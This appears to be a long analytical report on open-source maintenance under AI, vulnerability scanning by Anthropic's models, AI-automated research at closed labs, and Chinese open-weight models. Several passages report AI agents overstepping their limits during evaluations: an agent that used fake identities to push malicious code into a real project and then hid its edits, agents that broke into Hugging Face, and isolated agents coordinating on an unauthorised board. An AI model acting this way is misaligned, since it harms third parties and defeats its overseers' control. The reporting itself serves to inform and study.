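$$v = \frac{\zeta^{\theta}}{1 + \zeta^{\theta}}.$$

With $\theta = 3$, half of users go through AI when the two routes are equally good, and 70% do when the AI route is a third better. Developers build a package before they know how good it will be, and publish it only if they expect the reward to justify the work of documenting and maintaining it. AI reduces the work of building. But only direct users reward the developer, so the reward per user falls to $1 - v$ of what it was.

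At first, developers use AI and everybody else still uses packages directly. With Koren and colleagues' parameter values and $v = 0.7$, their formulas give about 16% more projects started and users about 5% better off. In the long run, when users switch too, the number of published packages falls to $1 - v$ of the original number, or 30%. Users' welfare falls to $(1-v)^{0.375}$, or about 64%, of its old level, even though the AI tools are better. AI lowers the cost of development by about 12%, which could make up for an 11% loss of reward per user, but the loss in this case is 70%. To keep as many developers starting projects as before, people who go through AI would have to bring in at least 84% as much reward as direct users.

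The result depends heavily on assuming that all of the reward comes from direct users. Koren and colleagues acknowledge this and calculate that projects could also survive if 84% of their income came from sources such as grants and company contracts, which they think is far more than most projects have. Curl fits the assumption badly, because companies that buy support contracts pay for Stenberg's work. Benkler would add that many small contributions need no income at all. The model also assumes each package has a single developer, so it leaves out the collaboration that peer production consists of.

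The model also holds the cost of maintenance fixed. It makes the number of published packages proportional to the reward per user divided by the cost of publishing and maintaining a package. If AI cut that cost by 70%, the cut would offset the entire loss of published packages. So far, though, curl's experience suggests that AI has made well-known projects more work to maintain.

Two people quoted in ITPro's *Will AI ring the death knell for open source?* reject the general claim, though they weren't responding to Koren and colleagues. Mike McQuaid, who leads Homebrew, a tool for installing software, calls it "far too dramatic" and says many people who didn't contribute before now do. Amanda Brock, head of the industry body OpenUK, suspects that Tailwind had a weak business plan, since many other projects are surviving. Neither offers figures, but curl's June release credited 102 contributors,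 about ten more than its previous record, so AI hasn't driven people away from every project.

### What Mythos Preview found

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding and exploiting security flaws to release to the public. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so they could repair important software before attackers had anything similar. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, according to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Finds 10,000+ CVEs in One Month*. The project had about 50 partners by late May, and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, reports that about 150 more organisations joined later.

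Most open-source maintainers were not among them. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and sent the maintainers reports. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes one flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. The flaw, which the maintainers have since fixed, would have let an attacker set up a fake bank website that looked genuine.

The table compares counts from May and November. Coopersmith (2026) passed on the May counts to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) published the November counts. The May figure in the first row comes from Anthropic's own update and covers only Mythos Preview, while the November figure includes other Claude models.

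| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported vulnerabilities with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without a patch tripled. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 vulnerabilities a day and maintainers fixed about 3. The true number of fixes is probably higher, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. Even so, several maintainers told Anthropic they were short of time, and some asked it to report more slowly. Companies that used a publicly available Claude model on their own code fixed over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic says the difference is largely because these companies were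 repairing code they owned, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the findings by November and judged 6,009 of them (94%) valid. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports without such a review, sometimes because maintainers asked for them that way. The security writer Bruce Schneier objected in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details. Anthropic now publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding so people can later check that the company hasn't changed the details, but outsiders still can't tell whether the unrevealed findings are real.

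Curl provides a rare independent check on Mythos Preview. Stenberg accepted an offer of access to the model but never received it. Someone else eventually ran it on curl and sent him the report. He writes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that the report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, of which his team accepted one and rated it low severity. The report also described about twenty ordinary bugs, with hardly any false alarms. Curl had already made between 200 and 300 fixes after using other AI tools for most of a year. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mostly marketing, though he thinks all the modern AI tools are much better at finding flaws in code than older software.

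A later scan with Anthropic's OSS Scanner produced 45 findings. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), the curl team accepted 5 as vulnerabilities and 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs, and one recommended a change that would have created the flaw it warned about. So 91% of the findings were real defects, but only 11% were vulnerabilities in the maintainers' judgement. This may help explain the 94% figure, because the outside firms count a finding as valid even if the maintainers are unlikely to fix it, for instance because an attacker couldn't normally reach the faulty code. Curl is also one of the most carefully checked programs, and a less carefully maintained project would probably have more serious flaws to find. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with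 an older Claude model.

### Does Linus's law survive?

Linus's law never fitted security flaws very well. In June, curl fixed a flaw that had been in its public code since March 2001. *[Daniel's week] June 26, 2026*, Stenberg's newsletter, adds that curl's twenty longest-lived vulnerabilities were all more than twenty years old when found. Anyone could have read that code, but few people want to check old code line by line. AI tools make checking easier, so open code may now get the scrutiny that Raymond assumed it would.

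Raymond and Torvalds both thought that finding a problem was harder than fixing it. For security flaws, fixing now seems to be the harder part. AI can draft a fix, but Stenberg finds that the draft is usually incomplete, and somebody who knows the program has to decide what it should do and make sure the change doesn't break anything for its users. AI has greatly increased the number of outside contributors to a project, but it hasn't added to the small group of core developers.

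The law also rested on the assumption that nobody controlled the reviewers. A few companies now own the best automated code reviewers and decide which projects are scanned, who may run the model and when maintainers learn the results. Evidence from curl suggests this control matters less than it first seemed, since tools from several suppliers found most of the flaws there. It matters more if Mozilla's experience is typical, because a volunteer whose project isn't on Anthropic's list would have to rely on weaker tools than those large companies use.

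Attackers can also read public code, and they don't report the flaws they find. VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, warns that some attackers will find the same flaws as Anthropic before Anthropic reports them. The scheduling company Cal.com stopped publishing its code in April 2026, after five years as an open-source company, to make it harder for attackers to scan. But the company loses outside help finding flaws, and anyone who has the old public version can keep studying it.

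The safety of open code therefore depends largely on whether maintainers can fix flaws before somebody exploits them. Judging by Anthropic's figures, most maintainers are falling behind. Curl has done better, but it has several experienced maintainers, some of whom work on it full time.

### Strangers who are not what they seem

Maintainers also have to decide whom to trust. XZ Utils is a small compression program included in most versions of Linux, and one tired volunteer had maintained it for years. Someone using the name Jia Tan did useful work on it for about two years, while other accounts, probably fake, complained that the maintainer was too slow and should share control, which he eventually did. In early 2024 Jia Tan added a backdoor that could have given its makers access to a huge number of servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it that March after noticing that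 logins took about half a second too long. The backdoor had not yet reached most users.

The public code helped Freund trace the problem, so openness was partly successful here. But reviewers had missed the backdoor, and he found it by luck. Leidel concludes that a burnt-out maintainer leaves a gap that someone malicious can fill. That is worrying because so many maintainers are now overloaded.

In July 2026 an AI agent tried something similar without being told to. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, was running a hacking exercise on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 runs, agents acted against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

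In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, apparently to complete its exercise. It researched the maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier messages to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. It also left messages offering to work with other agents, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

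AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. It hadn't told them to leave real people alone. In some runs, faulty instructions made the task look impossible, but agents also misbehaved in runs with sound instructions. AISI can't say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. The incident shows that a current model can carry out most of the steps of such a campaign by itself, but because of these test conditions, it doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

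The XZ attackers needed about two years of patient work to win one project's trust. The agent's campaign lasted at most four days and was much clumsier. But patience is easy for an AI agent, and someone could run hundreds of them, each doing useful work for a different project until its maintainer relied on it. AISI writes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Someone who has to deal with a report every day will find it harder to stay vigilant.

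### What helps maintainers

The same tools can take some work off maintainers. Curl uses AI programs to comment on proposed changes before people review them, and Stenberg says they regularly catch mistakes, though they don't replace human reviewers. AI can detect when code contradicts its own comments or the technical standard it should follow, which older tools did badly. Small projects that could never afford a security audit can now get a rough one cheaply.

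The flood of vulnerabilities might also be temporary. A program has a limited number of old flaws, and Stenberg says those in curl are slowly getting harder to find. As of May, the last one his team had rated as high severity dated from October 2023. In October 2026, Stenberg (2026) announced another flaw a week before releasing the fix and withheld the details until then, which suggests that he took it more seriously than most. If fixes eventually catch up, widely used open code could be safer than it was before AI. But new code will bring new flaws, and better models may find old ones that today's tools miss.

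### New rules for outsiders

Many projects have responded by relying less on strangers. Ladybird, a web browser, announced in June 2026 that it would no longer accept code changes from the public. Its developer Andreas Kling explained that a large patch used to be a reasonable sign of good faith because it took a lot of effort, and that this is no longer true. He wants the people who add code to the browser to be responsible for it. Ladybird remains open-source software because anyone can still read and fork its code. A rule like this would have stopped Jia Tan's first patch, but it also prevents honest newcomers from proving themselves in the usual way, by submitting patches.

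Homebrew still accepts outside contributions and uses bots to close low-effort submissions. McQuaid says this works, but he has not published how many good contributions the bots reject. Brock thinks good projects have always been selective about contributions, and that it was a mistake to see open source as a place where anybody can contribute.

Curl accepted no vulnerability reports throughout July 2026. Stenberg writes in *What the bliss taught us* (2026) that the maintainers felt relieved within days and went back to reviewing new features and taking holidays. No emergency came up, and several other projects did the same. This is good evidence that a break helps maintainers, but weaker evidence about security, because Stenberg didn't yet know whether attackers had gained anything, and the break did nothing to reduce the number of flaws people would report afterwards. He also belongs to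 security teams that took no break, and the reports they received hardly slowed down.

In late October curl began asking people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public. The team had previously handled these in private until a fix was out. *Scrutinize our assessments* invites outsiders to follow the reports and challenge the team's severity ratings. Curl is short of people to sort and judge reports, and this change lets Raymond's crowd of outside contributors help. Attackers can read the reports too, so public reporting suits only flaws that do little damage. The change is too recent to have produced results.

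None of these rules pays for more maintainers. During curl's July break, paying customers still got help with security problems, which gave companies that depend on curl a reason to buy a support contract, but none did. Stenberg takes this to mean that they weren't worried, but they may just be used to getting the work for free. Koren and colleagues propose that AI companies pay projects according to how much their agents use them, much as Spotify pays musicians. Brock would like more countries to copy Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, which supports maintainers with public money. She warns that this money has to be dependable, because volunteers tend to leave once others are paid to do the work and are hard to get back if the funding ends.

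## AI research done by AI inside closed companies

AI tools have brought the open-source project curl more outside help than its maintainers can check. The companies that make these tools get the same kind of help from newer models, and they have far more compute to run them. If AI does most AI research, these advantages could favour closed companies even if openness was the better way to organise people.

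Open projects compete by attracting contributors, who in Benkler's account match themselves to tasks better than a manager can. But a company with AI agents, programs that work through long tasks on their own, can add researchers by running more copies of them. Its output depends mostly on how much compute it has and how good its model is. The company can also use its newest model, before releasing it or without ever releasing it, to build the next one.

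In one of Anthropic's scenarios, according to The Decoder, companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or 100,000, with people still choosing the direction. Such a company would probably keep secrets more easily than a larger one. Goertzel and Pitt warned that a member of a secret group might defect, but that is less likely with 100 people than with 100,000.

In *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that nearly all progress in frontier algorithms now happens inside the leading laboratories, which have stopped publishing it, so he expected open models to fall behind. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027”* (2025) quotes this prediction and argues that it wasn't holding up well, because Epoch AI estimated that open models were only about a year behind.

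### What 10,000 volunteers would add

Research on AI methods needs people or agents to think of ideas and write the code for testing them, and it needs compute to run the tests. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula for combining the two:

$$P \propto L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

Here $P$ is the pace of software progress, $L$ is research labour (human or AI) and $C$ is the compute available for research.

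A project with 1,000 full-time researchers and no agents would double its labour if 10,000 volunteers each gave it four hours a week, a tenth of a full-time job. Doubling its labour would raise its pace by a factor of $2^{0.55}$, or about 1.46. Without the volunteers, the project would need 2.3 times as much compute to get the same improvement.

Suppose agents already do the work of another 100,000 researchers. The same volunteers then raise total labour from the equivalent of 101,000 researchers to 102,000, and the pace rises by only 0.5%. The project could get the same increase from 1.2% more compute.

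The formula overstates how much volunteers contribute, because in it extra labour always helps a little. If the project can run 10,000 experiments a month and its agents already propose 50,000, another thousand proposals add nothing unless they are better than the ones the project would have run anyway. Volunteers might then be more useful for judging which experiments are worth running or spotting wrong results.

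Agents also make a shortage of compute a much bigger disadvantage. Apertus used about an eightieth of the training compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. If a company had the same 80-fold advantage over an open project in research compute, and equally many people, it would progress $80^{0.45}$, or about 7, times as fast. The open project could make up for this with 36 times as many people. That is a huge number, but open projects are at least good at attracting people.

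If agents do all the work, labour also requires compute. Suppose the company and the open project use the same model and divide their compute between agents and experiments in the same proportion. With 80 times the compute, the company can run 80 times as many agents and experiments, and it progresses 80 times as fast. Doubling the agents' productivity raises the pace by only 46%, so a better model matters less in this formula than more compute. An open project would therefore be slowed much more by its lack of compute than by using an older model, unless the older model can't do the work at all.

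These numbers depend on the exponents, which are a modelling choice. The example also treats a volunteer's hour as equal to an employee's, which Benkler would dispute.

### What the companies measure

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. This figure comes from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which is based on ratings of how much of each piece of work the model does and how much people do. People supervised the work that Claude led. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the models' errors could affect the result. Anthropic also counted about 30,000 agents running at a time on one platform, but that number is a weak measure of output by itself, because many of the agents could be doing small tasks or repeating failed ones.

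In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, agents in its research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the time people worked.

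The 3.1 figure measures running time. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that it reflects how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks whose outcome could be determined. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning was only a tiny part of what the agents wrote, which supports the idea that people remain more useful for deciding what to do.

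Agents on this scale are expensive. The median OpenAI researcher by agent usage was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, or more than $150,000 over 250 working days. At that rate, an open project would need more than $150 million a year to equip the 1,000 full-time equivalents in the example. It could save money by running an open-weight model, and OpenAI presumably pays less than its own list price.

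### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. It saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but didn't ask to try the models itself. It also saw records of compute and staff numbers, read internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

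METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR mainly used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, and compared how fast that number grew before and after October 2025. It dated each unreleased model by when most Anthropic employees got access.

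Other ways of doing the calculation give different answers:

| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other assumptions about how difficult the tasks are | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from other companies | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's technical report on its Haiku 5.5 model | 1.7 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

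Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that the 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about task difficulty. METR thought that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. At the bottom of that range, there would be hardly any acceleration. METR also warned that Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and that the index consists of tasks that are easy to check. Models could be improving more slowly at research that has no clear right answer.

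METR also based its judgement on evidence it could not publish, so it probably has stronger grounds than the benchmark figures alone provide. But not everyone on its team agreed with the conclusion.

People outside Anthropic could hardly have detected the change from released models. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* explains that the public models alone were consistent with a single jump at Mythos Preview and no lasting change in speed. Data on three newer models, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, made a lasting change more plausible. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that Anthropic finished training them in July, August–September and September–October, and had released none of them when METR published its assessment. Anthropic's employees were already using its most capable internal model, so a rival that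 copied its best public model in October would have copied one that Anthropic had already replaced internally.

Anthropic had been more cautious in public. In an August report, it said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that a private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The August statement is therefore weak evidence against a doubling.

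### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors mattered a lot in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try many more ideas, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

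In informal Slack polls, the company's employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. If that held for all research labour, and compute had stayed the same, Tadepalli's formula would predict a pace almost 4 times as fast, well above what METR found. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by as much.

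Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing for himself, based his estimate on the amount of code instead. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming the code is as good and as concise as before, he concludes that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree, and Kwa says that Claude checked his mathematics but no other person did. Even if he is right, doubling the pace of progress through labour alone would take 3.5 times as much labour under Tadepalli's formula.

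Tadepalli argues that METR attributes too much of the acceleration to AI. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used to train models, but research compute is used to test ideas. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so the company has a strong reason to buy more research compute at the same time. Once he accounts for this, AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50%. The formula gives a similar result. When labour and research compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the growth, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. This reasoning holds only if Anthropic increased its research compute that much.

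If AI labour was the main cause of the acceleration, an open project that obtained an equally good model could share much of the speed-up, but if research compute was also necessary, the project would need compute as well.

OpenAI's experience in August suggests that research compute is scarce. The company restricted work on its new model, Astra, to more secure systems because of the model's possible hacking ability. In the following week, the GPUs allocated to Astra-class experiments fell by 59.2%, but other experiments took up about 85% of the freed capacity. Researchers apparently had plenty of other experiments to run, so thousands more people with ideas would have been competing for the same GPUs.

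METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this finding because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. It also concluded that AI cannot yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model. So the example with 100,000 agents is still hypothetical, and skilled people still matter a great deal at both companies.

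### Whether followers can keep up

Closed companies have had trouble keeping their methods secret. A commenter on *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027”* recalls that other developers reproduced the technique behind the first reasoning models within months of their appearance. One team spent about $4,500 training a 1.8-billion-parameter model that could compete with frontier models at school mathematics, though the commenter found it "hilariously awful" at everything else. Developers who know that a technique works can avoid most of the failed experiments that the leader had to run.

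AI may make this copying easier. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test in which a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had mastered the test fifteen months later. This ability helps open projects copy methods published with their code and data, but it helps much less when a company publishes neither.

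An author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, replied in the same discussion that a year's lag could mean "irrelevance" once AI is improving itself quickly. METR's estimate suggests why. If the leader moves twice as fast as before, a follower still one year behind lacks progress that would once have taken two years. If the leader moves ten times as fast, the follower lacks ten years' worth.

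But a model that is irrelevant to the competition can still do harm. The post's objection is that if a frontier model of early 2028 could plan the release of a deadly organism, open models could do the same by early 2029. The scenario's author thinks that far more capable AIs would by then find the people attempting it, or limit the damage. The public's safety would then depend on a few companies or governments having much stronger AI than everyone else and using it well. Musk and Altman hoped for nearly the opposite in 2015, a balance among many AIs.

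### Mistakes that outsiders could not see

On 11–13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face, the company that had organised BigScience. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. It then temporarily shut down the service that its agents ran on during training. METR reported after a separate investigation in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board.

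Ten days after OpenAI's discovery, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured evaluations going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency.

In the Hugging Face case, the victim had the symptoms and OpenAI had the records that could explain them. Raymond thought bugs in secret software were slow to fix because of this division. If OpenAI had published the model's weights, outsiders could have tested whether the model tended to attack other computers, but they would still have needed the logs to learn how OpenAI had connected its agents and what the agents were doing that week.

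Agents' messages are mostly text, so people can read them, unlike model weights, and the crowd of reviewers Raymond described could be quite good at spotting problems in them. But a frontier company's logs also contain its research and sometimes working attack methods, so OpenAI could not have safely published all of its logs.

Closed development does make a mistake like this easier to stop and investigate. OpenAI could stop its agents as soon as it understood the problem. If thousands of people had been running the same model on their own machines, nobody could have stopped every copy, and most users would have kept no records to examine.

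Secrecy can also hide weak reasoning from people who would have corrected it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research. The argument relied partly on a staff survey with too few people and overly coarse questions. It also did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely, a kind of acceleration METR was reporting on by November. Anthropic could have received these criticisms much earlier if it had shown its draft to more outsiders.

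Outsiders can't examine METR's November assessment in the same way. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. METR says readers therefore have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions make the work harder to check, but said that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. This is a real concern if close races make developers less careful, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. But a company that only wanted to protect its business would say the same thing, and the public can't tell how much was redacted for each reason.

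The company also decides what follows from the evidence. Anthropic wrote its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration" and decides whether it has crossed it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from METR's assessment and Anthropic's safety policy that the company seemed to have done so, thezvi reports. OpenAI thinks the law should require AI companies to track publicly how close they are to AI that improves itself. thezvi wants the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic's evidence, including METR's full report of about 100 pages. If Congress kept the documents confidential, elected officials could check METR's reasoning without revealing Anthropic's methods to its rivals.

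## Open-weight models from Chinese companies

Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models private, so people who want to run a strong model on their own machines mostly use a Chinese one. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) have each released a model that was the best open-weight model or close to it. Outsiders can use and change these models, but the companies develop them in private and can stop releasing new ones.

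### Three releases

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI showed its first reasoning model. Investors had assumed that Chinese companies were much further behind, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July 2026 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in August.

| | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 |
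|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 671 billion | 2.8 trillion | 753 billion |
| Parameters used per token | 37 billion | 104 billion | 40 billion |
| Licence | MIT, a standard open-source licence | Moonshot's own | Close to MIT, with one added condition |
| Training data | Not released | Not released | Not released |

All three are "mixture of experts" models. Much of each model consists of many small networks, called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. K3 has 896 experts and uses 16 at a time. This saves computation, but the machines running the model still have to hold all the weights.

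DeepSeek published its training method as well as its weights. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that an earlier version, R1-Zero, reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek therefore first trained R1 on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then used reinforcement learning. Next, it had the model produce many answers, kept the good ones and trained on them along with other kinds of text. A last round of reinforcement learning was meant to make the model more helpful, less harmful and better at reasoning.

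Moonshot released K3 along with a technical report and some of the software it uses to run large models, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the page that accompanies the weights, covers the model's design and lists dozens of test scores but doesn't describe the training data.

Moonshot AI lets anyone use, change and share K3 for free under its licence, with two main conditions. A business that sells access to models needs a separate agreement once it and its affiliates earn more than $20 million in any 12 months. Very large commercial products must display the name "Kimi K3". Willison (2026) notes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the licence for the previous model, K2, had only the naming condition, and that Moonshot calls K3 "open weight" rather than "open source".

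Z.ai made GLM-5.3 entirely by further training its predecessor, GLM-5.2. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) describes how AI agents built many of the practice tasks, while another agent checked that each task was solvable and graded the attempts. The model became much better at attacking software than Z.ai had intended, so the company held back the weights for about two weeks of safety tests. *GLM-5.3*, a review by the Italian IT firm noze, dates the weights' release to 25 August. Under the licence, companies that sell access to models and have revenue above $10 billion must pass a security review before using GLM-5.3 commercially, and Z.ai decides what the review covers. That condition alone disqualifies the licence under the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, though it will affect hardly any users.

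### Private work, published results

None of these models came from peer production. Employees chose the data, designed the training and decided when to stop. On Hugging Face's page for GLM-5.3, outsiders have recently posted a fix for the template that formats conversations, new test results, a price comparison and several complaints. These posts are useful, but they don't change what the model learned. Within about a week of the release, outsiders had also made compressed versions that need less memory, and people had downloaded one set of these more than 74,000 times. Lee and colleagues found hobbyists doing this kind of work around models.

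The companies also benefit from open-source development. SiliconANGLE reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 with open-source tools. However, anyone who finds a fault in the model has to wait for Z.ai to fix it in the next version or try to train it out of their own copy.

Epoch AI's estimates suggest that bigger training runs don't explain why these companies' models beat public ones such as Apertus, at least before K3. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, took about $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train, slightly less than Apertus. It scored 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, close to GPT-5's 150, while Apertus could solve almost none of the contest mathematics that GPT-5 solved easily. Kimi's mixture-of-experts design gets more out of each operation, and Apertus had little training in reasoning. The companies had also trained earlier models and run many experiments, which estimates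 for a single run leave out. A lack of compute limited BLOOM and Apertus, but a public project with as much compute as Moonshot would also need similar experience to match its models.

The Chinese companies are fairly small. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, writes that DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. 80,000 Hours estimates that the US has roughly 16 times as much computing power available for AI as China.

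Chinese companies have several reasons to give their models away. *GLM-5* (2026), Z.ai's report on an earlier model, says the release is meant to "empower the community". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points to more commercial motives. A release attracts investors and staff. It also lets a company get attention for a model that others run, which helps if it has too few chips to easily serve millions of users while training its next model. But it is hard to earn money this way. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) expects Chinese open-weight developers to run into funding trouble before their rivals, and expects the effect on their models to show three to nine months later. A company in that position might well stop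 releasing the weights of its best model and charge for access instead.

### How far behind they are

The capability gap is how many months the best open-weight models are behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI has estimated it several times, in *Open-weight models* and elsewhere. The UK's AI Security Institute measured it for hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and the largest recent figure is in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

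| Date | Source | What it covers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General capability, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General capability, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Hacking benchmarks | 6 to 7 months |
| November 2026 | Tom's Hardware | Projection for Chinese models | Up to 9 months |

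For its May estimate, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day and looked for the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated the index many times from resampled test results, and counted an open model as having caught up with an older leader if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. This test is generous, and the average gap is six months if the open model's estimated score has to be higher than the older leader's.

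Epoch AI gives two reasons why even that estimate may be too small. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder at improving scores on public ones. Companies with closed models also don't always release their best models. In October, for example, Anthropic's staff were using models that nobody outside the company could buy.

AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also tested models on a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has few of them. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months,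 so open models were catching up on its tests.

Both of those closed models came out before Mythos Preview, and AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat Mythos's jump in hacking ability. On the hardest tasks, the difference was still large in July. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that, in tests by the American and British governments, Kimi K3 couldn't run code of its own choosing on the target in any of 41 tests, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in 20 on average. In Z.ai's own testing, GLM-5.3 then scored 54% on the benchmark those tests came from, up from 24% for its predecessor. Claude Mythos 5 scored 78%. Epoch AI used different tests from AISI, so its October figure isn't evidence that the gap had grown, even though it is higher than the bottom of AISI's range.

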